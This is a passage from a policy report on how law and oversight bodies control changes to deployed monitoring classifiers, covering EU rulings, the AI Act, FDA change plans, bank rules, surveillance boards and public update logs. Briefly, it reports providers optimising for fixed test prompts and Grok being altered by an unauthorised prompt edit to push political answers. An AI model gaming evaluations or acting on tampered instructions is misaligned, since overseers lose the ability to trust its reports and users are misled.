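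Automatic thresholds are a harder case because nobody chooses each new value. With an alert cap like U.S. Bank's, the cut-off shifts as traffic changes. A cap isn't a self-learning system, so paragraph 194 may not cover it. But if a cap makes a passenger's result depend on who else is flying that day, it is hard to call the criteria pre-determined.

### A monthly update with an official's signature

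Suppose a police unit retrains its model every month and an official signs a form approving each new version. A literal reading of "intervention or review" might require no more than this. But if the official has seen only accuracy figures, the signature means little, because two equally accurate versions can flag mostly different people.

To review an update properly, the official would need to know what had changed and be able to reject it. If the model is a points system with ten criteria, the official can read the new weights. Nobody can review a large neural network that way, but the official could run both versions on the same bookings and examine the passengers whose classification changed. This may not reveal the reason for any particular match.

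The monthly points system would therefore probably pass, but the neural network probably wouldn't, because it is too hard to explain. A version of the network that never changed would have the same problem.

Paragraph 194 doesn't require the reviewer to be independent of the police. In a judgment on automated analysis to prevent terrorism, the CJEU did require effective review by a court or an independent body whose decision is binding. That review concerns the decision to authorise the analysis, so an independent reviewer wouldn't necessarily examine each monthly version.

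### Input shift and the duty to update

Input shift doesn't violate paragraph 194 of the CJEU ruling, because the criteria and their weights stay the same, but other parts of the ruling cover its effects. Police units must review their criteria regularly, update them when the circumstances that justified them change, and use experience to reduce false positives. For example, if last-minute tickets become popular with holidaymakers, a criterion based on late booking will flag more innocent people, and the unit would have to reconsider it.

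The court also held that even neutrally worded criteria must not, in practice, put people with protected characteristics, such as ethnic origin or religion, at a particular disadvantage. A change in who flies could therefore make an unchanged criterion unlawful.

The ruling thus requires some changes and restricts how the police can make them. It doesn't specify how often the reviews must happen or what false-positive rate would require an update, so a unit could review its criteria once a year and miss a shift that lasted three months.

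### Search selectors and Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom

The European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. The United Kingdom* (2021) concerns bulk interception, in which intelligence agencies collect large volumes of communications and then search them using terms called selectors. A "strong selector", such as an email address, is linked to an identifiable person. In the British system, software used selectors and more complex queries to build an index of communications, and analysts could read only what was on the index.

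The court required safeguards at every stage. A body independent of the government, though not necessarily a court, must authorise the operation at the outset. Another independent authority must supervise the later stages, including the choice and use of selectors, and the agencies must keep detailed records.

The British and Dutch governments argued that having to justify selectors in the authorisation would seriously restrict the effectiveness of bulk interception. The court accepted that listing every selector might not be feasible, because agencies use so many and need flexibility. But it held that the authorisation must at least identify the types or categories of selectors, since selectors determine which communications an analyst can examine.

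Strong selectors require more safeguards. The agency must justify each one, record the justification and have someone else in the agency verify it before using the selector.

Britain's rules met some of these requirements but lacked three safeguards. A government minister, rather than an independent body, issued the warrants, applications didn't have to list categories of selectors, and nobody had to approve strong selectors before use. Analysts did have to record why each new selector was necessary and proportionate, and an independent commissioner who inspected these records was impressed by their quality. The court found that good records and later inspection didn't make up for the missing approvals.

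### When the selector is a classifier

A classifier that chooses which intercepted messages an analyst reads does the same job as a list of selectors. By analogy, the authorisation should specify what kinds of messages the classifier looks for. The judgment doesn't set out how to apply the rule to a classifier, and the analogy is imperfect in several ways.

When an agency adds an email address to a list of selectors, an inspector can read the new entry, and the other entries work as before. Retraining a classifier can change how the agency treats every message without producing a readable entry. The closest equivalent to the analyst's written record would be a sample of messages that only the new version flags, with the reason each falls within the authorised category.

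Describing the category is also difficult. An authorisation might say "messages about planned attacks", but that wording doesn't determine the classifier's effective criteria. The European Court of Human Rights criticised a similar problem in the certificates that controlled what British analysts could read. Their descriptions were as general as material "providing intelligence on terrorism", which did little to restrict access. An authorisation for a classifier would be more meaningful if it included examples of what the classifier should and shouldn't flag, the types of data it may use and limits on its error rates.

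With such an authorisation, the agency could retrain the classifier or edit its prompt as long as the new version stayed within the category and limits. Adding "or glorify" to a prompt about threats would create a new category and so require a new authorisation. Moving the threshold is harder to classify because the category stays the same but the number of people affected may increase greatly. Limits on error rates would cover some of these changes.

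Face recognition fits the rule on strong selectors more closely, because each photograph on a watch list identifies one person, as an email address does. If a court extended the rule to watch lists, the police would have to justify every new photograph and get a colleague's approval before using it in a search. But the judgment is about secret bulk interception, and cameras in a public street may need different safeguards.

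The judgment also requires limits on how long interception lasts and independent supervision of each renewal. An expiry date forces a review of the system even if no one has edited it, which gives the reviewer a chance to notice input shift. The reviewer would need recent figures on what the classifier flags, since the original description wouldn't reveal the shift.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

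The AI Act imposes its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include AI in certain regulated products and AI for listed uses in eight areas, such as law enforcement and employment. A social network's moderation classifier probably isn't on the list. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must undergo a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, explains what happens when somebody later changes the system. A change is a "substantial modification" if the initial assessment didn't foresee or plan it and it either

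- affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or
- modifies the intended purpose for which the system was assessed.

The modified system then counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment. Whoever makes the change takes on the provider's legal duties, even if another company built the original. The new assessment may not have to cover the whole system, because EU product guidance doesn't require repeating tests on aspects the change didn't affect.

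The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory text, is slightly broader. It covers any change that "may affect" compliance, so an operator might need a new assessment before anyone shows that the change did affect it.

Systems that keep learning after release are an exception. Changes to them don't count as substantial if the provider determined the changes in advance, documented them and had them assessed at the outset. Medical device regulators use similar change plans.

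The AI Act's exception requires only that the changes be pre-determined, whereas the air-passenger ruling requires the criteria themselves to be pre-determined. A passenger-screening model that adjusted its own weights within approved limits could therefore qualify for the exception and still be unlawful under the passenger-data directive.

CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment, and therefore how wide those limits are. For the messaging service in the worked example, an assessment that allowed a false-positive rate of up to 2% would let the operator quadruple the number of wrong flags without a new assessment. But each update is still compared with the initial assessment, so the standard can't loosen from one update to the next.

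### Whether threshold and prompt changes count

The definition doesn't mention thresholds or prompts. According to CERRE, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026. The Commission had published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May, but these cover only which systems are high-risk, with guidance on compliance to follow (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*).

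CERRE illustrates the uncertainty with software that ranks job applicants. The customer might retrain it on the last twelve months of applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off using the vendor's settings. The vendor might replace the underlying language model. CERRE treats all three changes as ambiguous, and notes that lowering the cut-off can change the system's risks even though the code and training data stay the same.

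CERRE proposes that the guidelines list kinds of change that could affect compliance, including changes to safety thresholds and new system prompts that unlock capabilities. It also suggests numerical limits where feasible and examples of changes that do and don't count. CERRE's members include Apple and Microsoft, which have a stake in which changes count, although CERRE says its research is independent.

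Under these criteria, adding "or glorify" to a prompt would probably count if the initial assessment covered only threats, because it changes what the system is for. Correcting a comma probably wouldn't count, but rewording can also change decisions, so an operator would need to test the edit before concluding that it didn't affect compliance.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre discusses comparing a model's answers to individual items before and after a modification as one way to measure such effects. For a classifier, this would measure churn. The proposal concerns general-purpose AI models, though, and isn't a test for high-risk systems.

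Input shift alone probably isn't a substantial modification, because the definition requires a change to the system. But when a supplier updates one system, the inputs to another can shift. In an example from CERRE, a hospital uses one model to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to warn of deterioration afterwards. The second model sets its alert threshold according to the first model's estimate. An update to the first model might follow an approved plan and improve its accuracy, yet still make the second model's warnings worse. This might happen without either system undergoing a substantial modification.

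These duties are not yet in force either. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing delays to technical standards and national oversight. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

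### The case for fixed criteria

Fixed criteria mainly help judges and supervisors, who can compare the flags with a stable approved text. They do less to help people foresee how the state will treat them, which is another argument for fixing criteria. The European Court of Human Rights requires surveillance law to be accessible and foreseeable in its effects, but authorities can keep the detailed criteria secret, so a traveller often can't predict a flag even when the criteria stay the same.

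Fixed criteria also make it easier to explain a past decision. If the police retrain a model three times between March and June, they may be unable to explain a March match that a passenger challenges in June. They could solve this by keeping every version of the model and the data it used, but that wouldn't help them explain an opaque model's matches, even if the model had never changed.

Legislatures often change laws without treating people unequally in any objectionable way, which counts against the argument that equal treatment requires the same result for two people who do the same thing a month apart. It seems unfair to apply different rules to similar people at the same time, as an operator does when it tries a new prompt on a random half of its users. A change that applies to everyone from a set date avoids this.

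Fixed criteria can themselves produce unequal results when the population changes, as the earlier example of the gaming fans showed.

### The case for letting criteria change

The people a classifier is meant to find can change their behavior to avoid it. For example, a smuggler who learns that cash attracts attention can pay by card. Gerards notes that an algorithm that can't adapt to new data would quickly lose its relevance, but one that updates itself is hard to control.

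People can make the updates, as the air-passenger ruling requires, but human review delays each one. The delay matters little if the model decays slowly, as the sepsis model did over nine years, and matters more on a messaging service where users can invent a new code word in an afternoon.

Gerards warns that a self-learning system trained on biased data can also reinforce existing discrimination, much as the feedback loop does in the model of police patrols.

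But human control doesn't guarantee fairness either. Gerards points out that officials also think in stereotypes, and she doubts that human profiling would make fewer errors. An official who approves each update should therefore check the updated classifier's error rates for different groups.

Another rule in the air-passenger judgment offers a possible model for urgent updates. The police generally need approval from a court or independent authority before obtaining stored passenger data for a later investigation. In justified emergencies, the CJEU allows the review to come shortly afterwards. A similar rule for classifiers could let an urgent change take effect immediately but require the operator to reverse it if an independent reviewer didn't approve it within a few days.

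## Change plans and approval boards in practice

Several regulators and public bodies already control changes to deployed systems, and their experience is the most direct evidence of how change control works. New York's rules on bank transaction monitoring, US city ordinances on surveillance technology, an English police ethics committee and Dutch intelligence law all deal with monitoring people. US change plans for medical devices and US guidance on banks' models have other purposes, so anyone who borrows from them has to adapt them.

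### Plans approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally authorises a medical device in its current form. Later changes generally require another submission, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A manufacturer can avoid this for changes it foresees by describing them in a predetermined change control plan in its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

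The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications states what will change. The FDA recommends including only a "limited number" of modifications, according to FDA Law Blog's *Small change FDA's final predetermined change control plan PCCP guidance ditches ML* (2025).
- The modification protocol states how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change, and what results the new version must achieve.
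- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes, including bias, both one by one and in combination.

Healthcare Dive reports that every change must stay within the device's intended use. A manufacturer that departs from its change plan needs a new submission, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*. For a monitoring classifier, the intended use would be the category of content it is authorised to flag. A plan could let the operator retrain a threats classifier to recognise new slang, but not to flag praise for violence.

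One product updated under such a plan is Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes two requirements for the new version. It had to meet the original version's targets for sensitivity (the true-positive rate) and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate), and it had to perform no worse than the previous version, within a margin, for subgroups of patients. Neither requirement limits churn, but the fixed targets prevent the gradual loosening that is possible under Sandoval and Topcu's acceptance test, where each accepted version sets the standard for the next.

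Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis found plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024 alone, or 16.7%. The two studies evidently selected devices differently, since the first includes an average of about 265 devices a year and the second includes only 168 for 2024. Dabek and colleagues found that manufacturers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, so they suspect barriers that nobody has identified yet.

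About 90% of the plans listed the modifications, 83% described a protocol and 72% included an impact assessment. Of the plans that explained how users would learn of a change, 70% relied on new labels or instructions, and only 30% included a promise to write to users directly. These notices go to the hospital or doctor who uses the device. A regulator of monitoring classifiers would also have to decide what to tell the people being monitored.

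Neither count shows whether devices with plans work better than devices without them. The FDA's database of adverse events can't show this either, as *AEGIS* explains, because nobody has to report a gradual loss of accuracy. The EU AI Act has a similar exception, but the Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance description must be, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

### A sample plan for a threats classifier

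The following hypothetical plan covers the threats classifier in the worked example, which flags 5,895 of 1,000,000 messages a day at a threshold of 0.80. Before each update, the operator runs the originally approved version, the current version and the new version on the same week of messages.

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Modifications allowed | Retrain once a month under the approved labelling instructions; set the threshold anywhere from 0.78 to 0.82 |
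| Modifications excluded | New categories of content, new kinds of account data, a different base model |
| Protocol: accuracy | Catch at least 88% of threats in a fixed test set with labels from the time of approval |
| Protocol: total flags | Stay within 10% of the approved version's total |
| Protocol: churn | Differ from the current version on at most 0.3% of messages, and from the approved version on at most 0.5% |
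| Protocol: groups | Raise no large user group's flags per 1,000 messages by more than 10% above the approved version's |
| Protocol: human check | An independent reviewer reads 200 messages that only the new version flags, and can reject the update |
| Impact assessment | Up to about 590 more flags a day; senders of harmless messages bear most of the cost; the operator keeps the old version ready for 30 days |

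The churn limit of 0.3% allows 3,000 messages a day to change classification. If the number of flags stays the same, 1,500 messages join the flagged set and 1,500 leave it, so about a quarter of all flags are replaced. By the earlier rough estimate, ordinary retraining might replace about a fifth, so a much stricter limit could block routine updates. The operator should measure churn over a few trial retrainings before anyone sets the limit.

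The second churn limit exists because small changes add up. Twelve updates that each replaced a quarter of the flags could leave almost none of the original ones. Under the 0.5% limit, the operator would have to apply for a new plan once about 42% of the flags differed from those of the approved version. That could happen within a few months when slang is changing quickly.

The plan would have stopped several of the changes in the earlier examples. The update that replaced 86% of the flagged set was equally accurate, but it changed 1.02% of decisions, which exceeds the churn limit. Adding "or glorify" raises the number of flags by 34% and introduces an excluded category. The limit on total flags also applies to decreases, so an operator short of reviewers couldn't quietly cut its alerts as U.S. Bank did.

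Because the versions process the same messages, a riot that doubled the number of threats wouldn't break any limit. But this also means the plan can't detect input shift, so the operator needs to monitor live flags separately. The plan also leaves out the escalation criterion, so an operator could comply with every line of the plan and still start referring ten times as many flagged users to the police.

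### Bank rules on changes

New York's Part 504 governs software that flags bank customers' transactions, so it is already a rule on changes to monitoring systems. It took effect in January 2017 and covers state-regulated banks, check cashers and money transmitters, which must certify to the state regulator that they comply. WilmerHale's *NYDFS issues final rule requiring certification of compliance with AML transaction monitoring* (2016) quotes the regulator's reason for adopting the rule: "a lack of robust governance, oversight, and accountability at senior levels".

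The rule, as reproduced by Justia, requires an institution to document its detection scenarios and the assumptions, parameters and thresholds behind them. The institution must test its monitoring program before and after implementation, and keep checking whether the thresholds are still relevant. It also needs policies to ensure that changes are "defined, managed, controlled, reported, and audited".

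The passage on changes isn't limited to material changes, so a bank can't avoid it by calling a lower threshold a minor adjustment. The rule also requires adequate funding and qualified staff, which addresses the shortage behind U.S. Bank's alert caps, although it doesn't cover U.S. Bank directly because that bank has a national charter. The rule doesn't require a bank to get the regulator's consent before changing a threshold or to publish how many customers the change affected. An inspector can reconstruct what happened, but the rule gives customers and researchers no way to find out whether changes made monitoring better or worse.

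Three US banking regulators loosened federal guidance on banks' models in April 2026, when they issued the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It replaced guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The new guidance advises banks to validate a model before first use, to have independent experts who can challenge it and get it changed, and to check whether it still works as clients, products and markets change. That last check would cover input shift.

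The guidance is not enforceable. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices. The guidance also excludes generative AI and simple rule-based software, so if a bank replaced a statistical monitoring model with a language model and a policy prompt, the new system would not be covered. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three regulators, announces a plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

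The guidance also suits monitoring poorly because it defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. Under that definition, a customer's loss of an account after a wrong flag counts mainly if the mistake costs money. A regulator that adapted the guidance to monitoring classifiers would have to expand the definition to include harm to the people the classifiers flag.

### Three triggers for disclosure and retesting

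Both sets of bank rules leave the operator to decide how much scrutiny each change deserves. Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each of which places its own duty on AI model providers.

| Trigger | What sets it off | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in benchmark scores or in refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full evaluation |
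| Drift | A shift beyond a set limit in the answers to a large fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a system prompt, classifier, routing policy or other part of the deployed system | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger would be the most useful for monitoring classifiers, because it doesn't depend on anyone measuring the effect. Adding "or glorify" to a prompt would activate it even if the operator believed the edit changed nothing. A new threshold probably would too, if regulators counted the threshold as part of the classifier. But even a corrected comma would produce an entry, so important edits could be hard to find.

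None of the triggers would catch input shift, because the test prompts stay the same when the users change. They also would not catch a new police referral rule that human reviewers apply.

Abraham and Bucknall describe their thresholds as illustrative and don't say how to calibrate them. They also admit that providers may optimise for the test prompts while their systems change in other ways. Rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders secret ones would help, but Abraham and Bucknall accept that this wouldn't eliminate the problem.

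The comparison in the sample plan would be harder to manipulate if the regulator chose the week of messages after the operator had finished the new version. Unless the regulator had access to the messages and both versions, it would still depend on the operator to run the comparison honestly. Providers have reasons to resist any such scheme, since it would increase their costs and expose them to more audits. Abraham and Bucknall respond by pointing to aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices, where companies already follow formal rules on changes.

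### City councils and other approval boards

A trigger only requires the operator to act, whereas an approval board can object. Boards differ in their power and in what they see.

| Body | Power | What members see |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board | Advises the city council, which votes | A report on the technology's uses and effects, and a proposed policy for its use |
| Seattle's surveillance working group | Advises the city, whose council votes | The city's surveillance impact reports |
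| West Midlands Police ethics committee | Advises the chief constable and the police commissioner | Proposals from the force's data analysts |
| The Dutch TIB | Can block an operation before it starts | The minister's authorisation and the agency's reasons |
| The Dutch CTIVD | Can order agencies to stop some operations | Operations in progress |

City surveillance ordinances typically require a council vote before a department adopts a technology or uses it in a materially new way. San Diego passed one of the strictest in August 2022, after its police had used cameras in "smart" streetlights for investigations without the public's knowledge. Under the ordinance, a department publishes a report and holds community meetings, an advisory board of experts and residents has 90 days to make a recommendation, and the council votes (KPBS, *San Diego exempts police databases, security cameras from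 surveillance transparency law*, 2024).

The process was slow, taking about six months for each technology and including nine community meetings, one per council district, according to the City of San Diego's *Why City's Privacy Ordinance Needs Revisions*. StateScoop reports that more than 300 technologies needed review. If each had its own meetings, there would be at least 2,700. The ordinance's breadth was part of the problem, since the technologies listed for review included Google Maps and email newsletter software.

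The San Diego Union-Tribune (2024) reported that by January 2024 only one technology, a network of police cameras and licence plate readers, had completed the process, which took eight months. KPBS reports that "a handful" of technologies had completed it. Police had published reports on more than 70 technologies and sent about two dozen to the board. KPBS mentions no refusals, but with so few decisions, that is little evidence of whether the council would ever refuse.

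The city then loosened the law. It extended the grace period for technologies already in use from one year to four (City of San Diego, *O-21762*), and in January 2024 the council exempted police databases and fixed security cameras that protect city property. A seat on the advisory board stayed empty for a long time. KPBS (2024) reported in July that departments had still sent few of their technologies to the board.

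During the January meeting, a councilmember added an amendment exempting software that the police use to analyse data from approved or exempt sources. The police could therefore install approved cameras, later run a new classifier on the footage, and argue that the classifier needs no vote. Council president Sean Elo-Rivera, who voted against the changes, objected to exempting "software that supercharges the technology that has been approved".

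Seattle has had more experience. Seattle City Council's *CB 118930* (2017) replaced a 2013 surveillance ordinance. Critics of the 2013 ordinance had found no sign that departments submitted any operating protocols for approval in nearly four years. Under the newer law, the council approved a pilot of police cameras in October 2024, on condition that it would evaluate the results. Eleven months later, it voted on updates to the cameras and the police's real-time crime centre, according to Seattle City Council's *Council approves pair of public safety technology bills* (2025).

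The new vote shows that an ordinance can bring a changed system back to elected officials. But the crime centre had opened only in May 2025, so the council had less than four months of its operation to judge. The ordinance lets the police keep footage for up to 30 days. They currently store it locally for five unless an investigation needs it, but they could extend that to 30 without another vote. The Urbanist reports that the police use AI in the programme to recognise objects, though not faces. Whether recognising a new kind of object would require a vote presumably depends on how precisely the approved report describes the software.

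Advisers in Seattle have also had trouble being heard. Cynthia Spiess, a security researcher, told the South Seattle Emerald (*Seattle has ignored concerns over SPD use of surveillance technologies*, 2023) that the city's technology chief left all of the working group's recommendations out of a letter to the council. The chief said that existing police policy or the impact reports already addressed them. That may have been true of some recommendations, but the council couldn't judge that from a letter that omitted them.

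### A police committee and two Dutch supervisors

West Midlands Police and the area's elected police commissioner set up an ethics committee in 2019 to advise on the force's data projects. The committee publishes papers and minutes but has no veto. In 2020 it learned that a coding error had greatly inflated the reported accuracy of a model meant to predict who would commit serious gun or knife violence. The police had not yet used the model in operations when the members unanimously opposed continuing with it in that form.

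This case shows what specialists can do with technical evidence, but the conditions were favourable because the developers had found and disclosed the error themselves. A committee that depends on the force for its papers can't question a threshold change that nobody mentions. The minutes record the members' advice, but measuring their influence would require following each project and comparing the advice with what the force did.

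The Dutch system has stronger powers. Since 2018 the intelligence agencies have needed consent from an independent board, the TIB, for intrusive operations such as hacking, even after a minister has authorised them. The board has rejected only a small share of requests. It may be lenient, or agencies may prepare their requests carefully because the board might reject them.

The agencies complained that prior approval made them too slow when a target moved to another server. A temporary act in force since July 2024 loosened the rules for investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes. In some cases an agency can now follow a target to a new device without returning to the TIB. The CTIVD, a separate supervisor, watches the operation and can order the agency to stop it and delete the data. The agencies can appeal to the country's highest administrative court.

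A similar division could work for classifiers. A board would approve the category of content and the limits in advance, and a supervisor would see each prompt edit as it was made and could reverse it. The supervisor would need enough technical staff to keep up, and would act only after the new prompt had flagged some people. Because Dutch operations are secret, outsiders can't compare how many errors prior approval and continuous supervision each prevent.

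### The planned UK regulator

In November 2026 the UK government announced plans for a law on police face recognition and an independent body that could pause deployments. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that forces will have to show evidence from independent tests that the technology isn't biased by age, gender or race. The new body will be consulted on a code of practice. The government intends to put the framework in its Police Reform Bill, so there is no record yet of how the body uses its powers.

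The power to pause would address a weakness of purely advisory boards, but in the Police National Database case it would have helped only if the NPCC had told the regulator that it was lowering the threshold again. The ICO's late discovery of the bias suggests that regular contact isn't enough, so the law would need to require reports of such changes, including the threshold and the test results for each ethnic group.

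Pausing a whole system also stops its correct matches. To weigh that loss, the regulator would need to know what face recognition achieves, but the government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live face recognition. The Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from its live cameras in the year to September 2025, but that figure doesn't show how many of those people the police would have found anyway. In the database case, an order to restore the higher threshold might have been a better remedy than a pause.

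Simon Randall, chief executive of the video privacy company Pimloc, complains that the government hasn't explained who can access the data, how they can share it or how long they can keep it. Participants in the government's consultation wanted regular audits and members of the public on the oversight body.

### Emergency changes that expire

Review by San Diego's board alone can take 90 days, which is too long to wait when users invent a new code word. If every change to a classifier needed prior approval, the operator would have to ignore threats it already knew how to recognise while it waited. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, an urgent need may justify using a model before validation, provided that the bank considers the model's limitations, informs the people affected by them within the bank's own processes and adds controls such as limits on use. The guidance sets no deadline for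 finishing the validation.

An expiry date would add one. Suppose the operator of the threats classifier lowers its threshold during a crisis by the same amount as in the earlier worked example. Over three days, the classifier catches 150 more threats and wrongly flags about 45,000 more messages, which may be acceptable in a crisis. If the setting stays in place for two months, it produces nearly 900,000 extra wrong flags.

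Temporary settings tend to last because somebody has to decide to end them, and that person may be blamed if the system then misses a threat. Meta's lowered thresholds were still in place two months after the attack that prompted them, and San Diego's one-year grace period became four years. These are only a few cases, and a temporary change that ended on time would rarely make the news, so this evidence doesn't establish how often emergency powers persist.

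Under automatic expiry, the operator stores an end date with the new threshold, and the software returns to the old value unless somebody outside the operator approves a renewal. The renewal request should include the number of extra flags, the share that reviewers dismissed and the number of threats found only because of the change. A hard limit on renewals would be safer than relying on the approver's independence, since San Diego's elected council kept relaxing its own law. But the limit could do harm if it ended the measure during an attack, so the operator should be able to apply for ordinary approval while the temporary threshold is in force.

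Restoring the threshold doesn't reopen accounts that the operator closed during the crisis. The later review should therefore cover the people whose messages scored between the temporary threshold and the normal one. If the operator keeps the scores, it can list these people and start with those who lost their accounts or were referred to the police.

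## Public update logs

A public update log would give everyone outside the operator, including the people the classifier monitors, a dated account of each change. An approval board may learn of a change before it takes effect, but the people being monitored usually don't.

### What an entry has to contain

A useful entry lets a reader work out which version of the classifier checked a particular message, who approved that version and what difference that version made. It needs a version number, a date, the component that changed, the reason, the approver, the measured effect and a way to reverse the change. The component may be a rule that people apply, such as OpenAI's looser rule for police referrals, which a log limited to software would have omitted.

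The operator should run the old and new versions of the classifier on a fixed test set to isolate the effect of the update. It should also measure live flag rates for each group to see who is flagged more often afterward. Live rates also change with events, so a riot in the same week could make a minor update look drastic.

The following invented entry records the lower threshold from the worked example, with an added split by age.

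| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Threats classifier 4, settings 8 (replaces settings 7) |
| In force from | 2 March 2026, 09:00 |
| Component | Score threshold, from 0.80 to 0.70; same model and labelling instructions |
| Reason | Reviewers found real threats among messages scoring just below 0.80 |
| Approver | Head of user safety, with the independent reviewer's consent because 0.70 is outside the approved range |
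| Fixed test set | Threats caught: 900 of 1,000 before, 950 after. Harmless messages flagged: 500 of 100,000 before, 2,000 after |
| Live flags per 1,000 messages | All users: 5.9 before, 20.9 after. Under 18: 8.0 before, 50.0 after. Adults: 5.7 before, 17.7 after |
| Flags that reviewers dismissed | 85% before, 95% after |
| Reversal | Restore settings 7; recheck every account penalised for a message that scored from 0.70 up to 0.80 |

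The operator could publish most of this on the day of the change and add the live figures a week later.

An operator could accurately describe the same change as "improved detection", since the classifier now catches 95% of threats instead of 90%. That description would leave out the roughly 300 wrong flags for each extra threat caught, and that flags rose sixfold on teenagers' messages but threefold on adults'. An operator could also write "improved detection" after adding "or glorify" to a policy prompt, or after retraining a model so that most of the messages it flags are different. A user banned for a message on 3 March would have no way to find out that the same message might have passed on 1 March.

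### Published chatbot prompts

Two AI companies have published something close to an update log, though for chatbots rather than monitoring classifiers. They release their system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with each conversation. Changing a few words in a system prompt, as in a policy prompt, can change how the whole system behaves.

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, began after an incident in May 2025. Someone edited the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X at about 3:15 one morning, without authorisation, so that it gave a particular answer on a political topic. According to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI then promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public could comment on "every prompt change that we make to Grok".

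The log proved incomplete within two months. In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that xAI blamed an outdated instruction mistakenly included in the prompt. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison points out that this text doesn't appear in the published history. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it went live.

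xAI no longer seems to maintain the log. In September 2026 the project list on xAI's GitHub page gave 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update to the prompts, while the company had updated other projects that same month. Perhaps xAI hadn't edited a prompt in ten months, but an outsider can't distinguish that from a company that has stopped publishing.

Anthropic still keeps its log, with an archive that goes back to July 2024. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains an entry dated 9 November 2026. Outsiders can compare versions because the entries include the full text of each prompt. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) describes an automated service he built that checks for new prompts daily and summarises the differences.

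The entries don't include reasons, approvers or measured effects. When Anthropic added a long passage against reproducing song lyrics, Willison could only guess that a recent lawsuit by music publishers had prompted it. The archive is also incomplete. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that for current models the company publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic's page didn't include that explanation in late October 2026.

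The published prompt for Opus 5 also mentions classifiers. Some of them trigger warnings to the model, and a safeguards system redirects certain questions from a more capable model to Opus 5. The prompt includes Anthropic's estimate that this happens in under 5% of sessions on average. These passages don't give the classifiers' criteria or thresholds, so someone who read every log entry could still miss a change in what the classifiers flag.

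Most other companies publish less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found no published system prompts for the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. In April 2026, Willison wrote in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the prompts of its chat products.

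### The UK's algorithm records

The UK government keeps a public register of the algorithmic tools that public bodies use in decisions about people. Each record follows a template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The government's guidance for filling it in, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), calls for the model's version, its performance, any subgroup checks, and the senior person accountable for the tool. Old versions of a record stay in a dated archive.

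Few algorithmic transparency records were published in the UK until the government required them. The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counts 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them published in the previous twelve months. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports a total of 125 by April 2026, and says departments had met a target to publish records for all the relevant tools they had identified as of March 2025.

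Nobody can say what share of all tools that represents. A minister told Parliament in February 2026 that no central system counts the AI tools in use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The requirement is government policy, not law, and the government enforces it by making teams commit to publishing a record before they receive money for a new tool. Lowering a threshold on an existing tool may cost nothing, so it would not trigger this check.

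The records also describe a tool at one moment instead of tracking its changes. The guidance recommends reviewing the records "every few months", so a threshold could fall and rise again between two reviews without the change being recorded. Government staff check each record for clear language and missing fields but don't assess the tool itself. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026) describes the register as self-declared, without review or verification.

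The requirement does not cover police forces, which run some of the most consequential monitoring classifiers. DSIT's *Response*, a reply by the UK's science and technology department to a freedom of information request, lists only two police records. National police guidance now expects forces to complete these records, but in January 2026 the government opposed an amendment that would have made doing so a legal duty, arguing that it had designed the standard for departments and their agencies (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026)).

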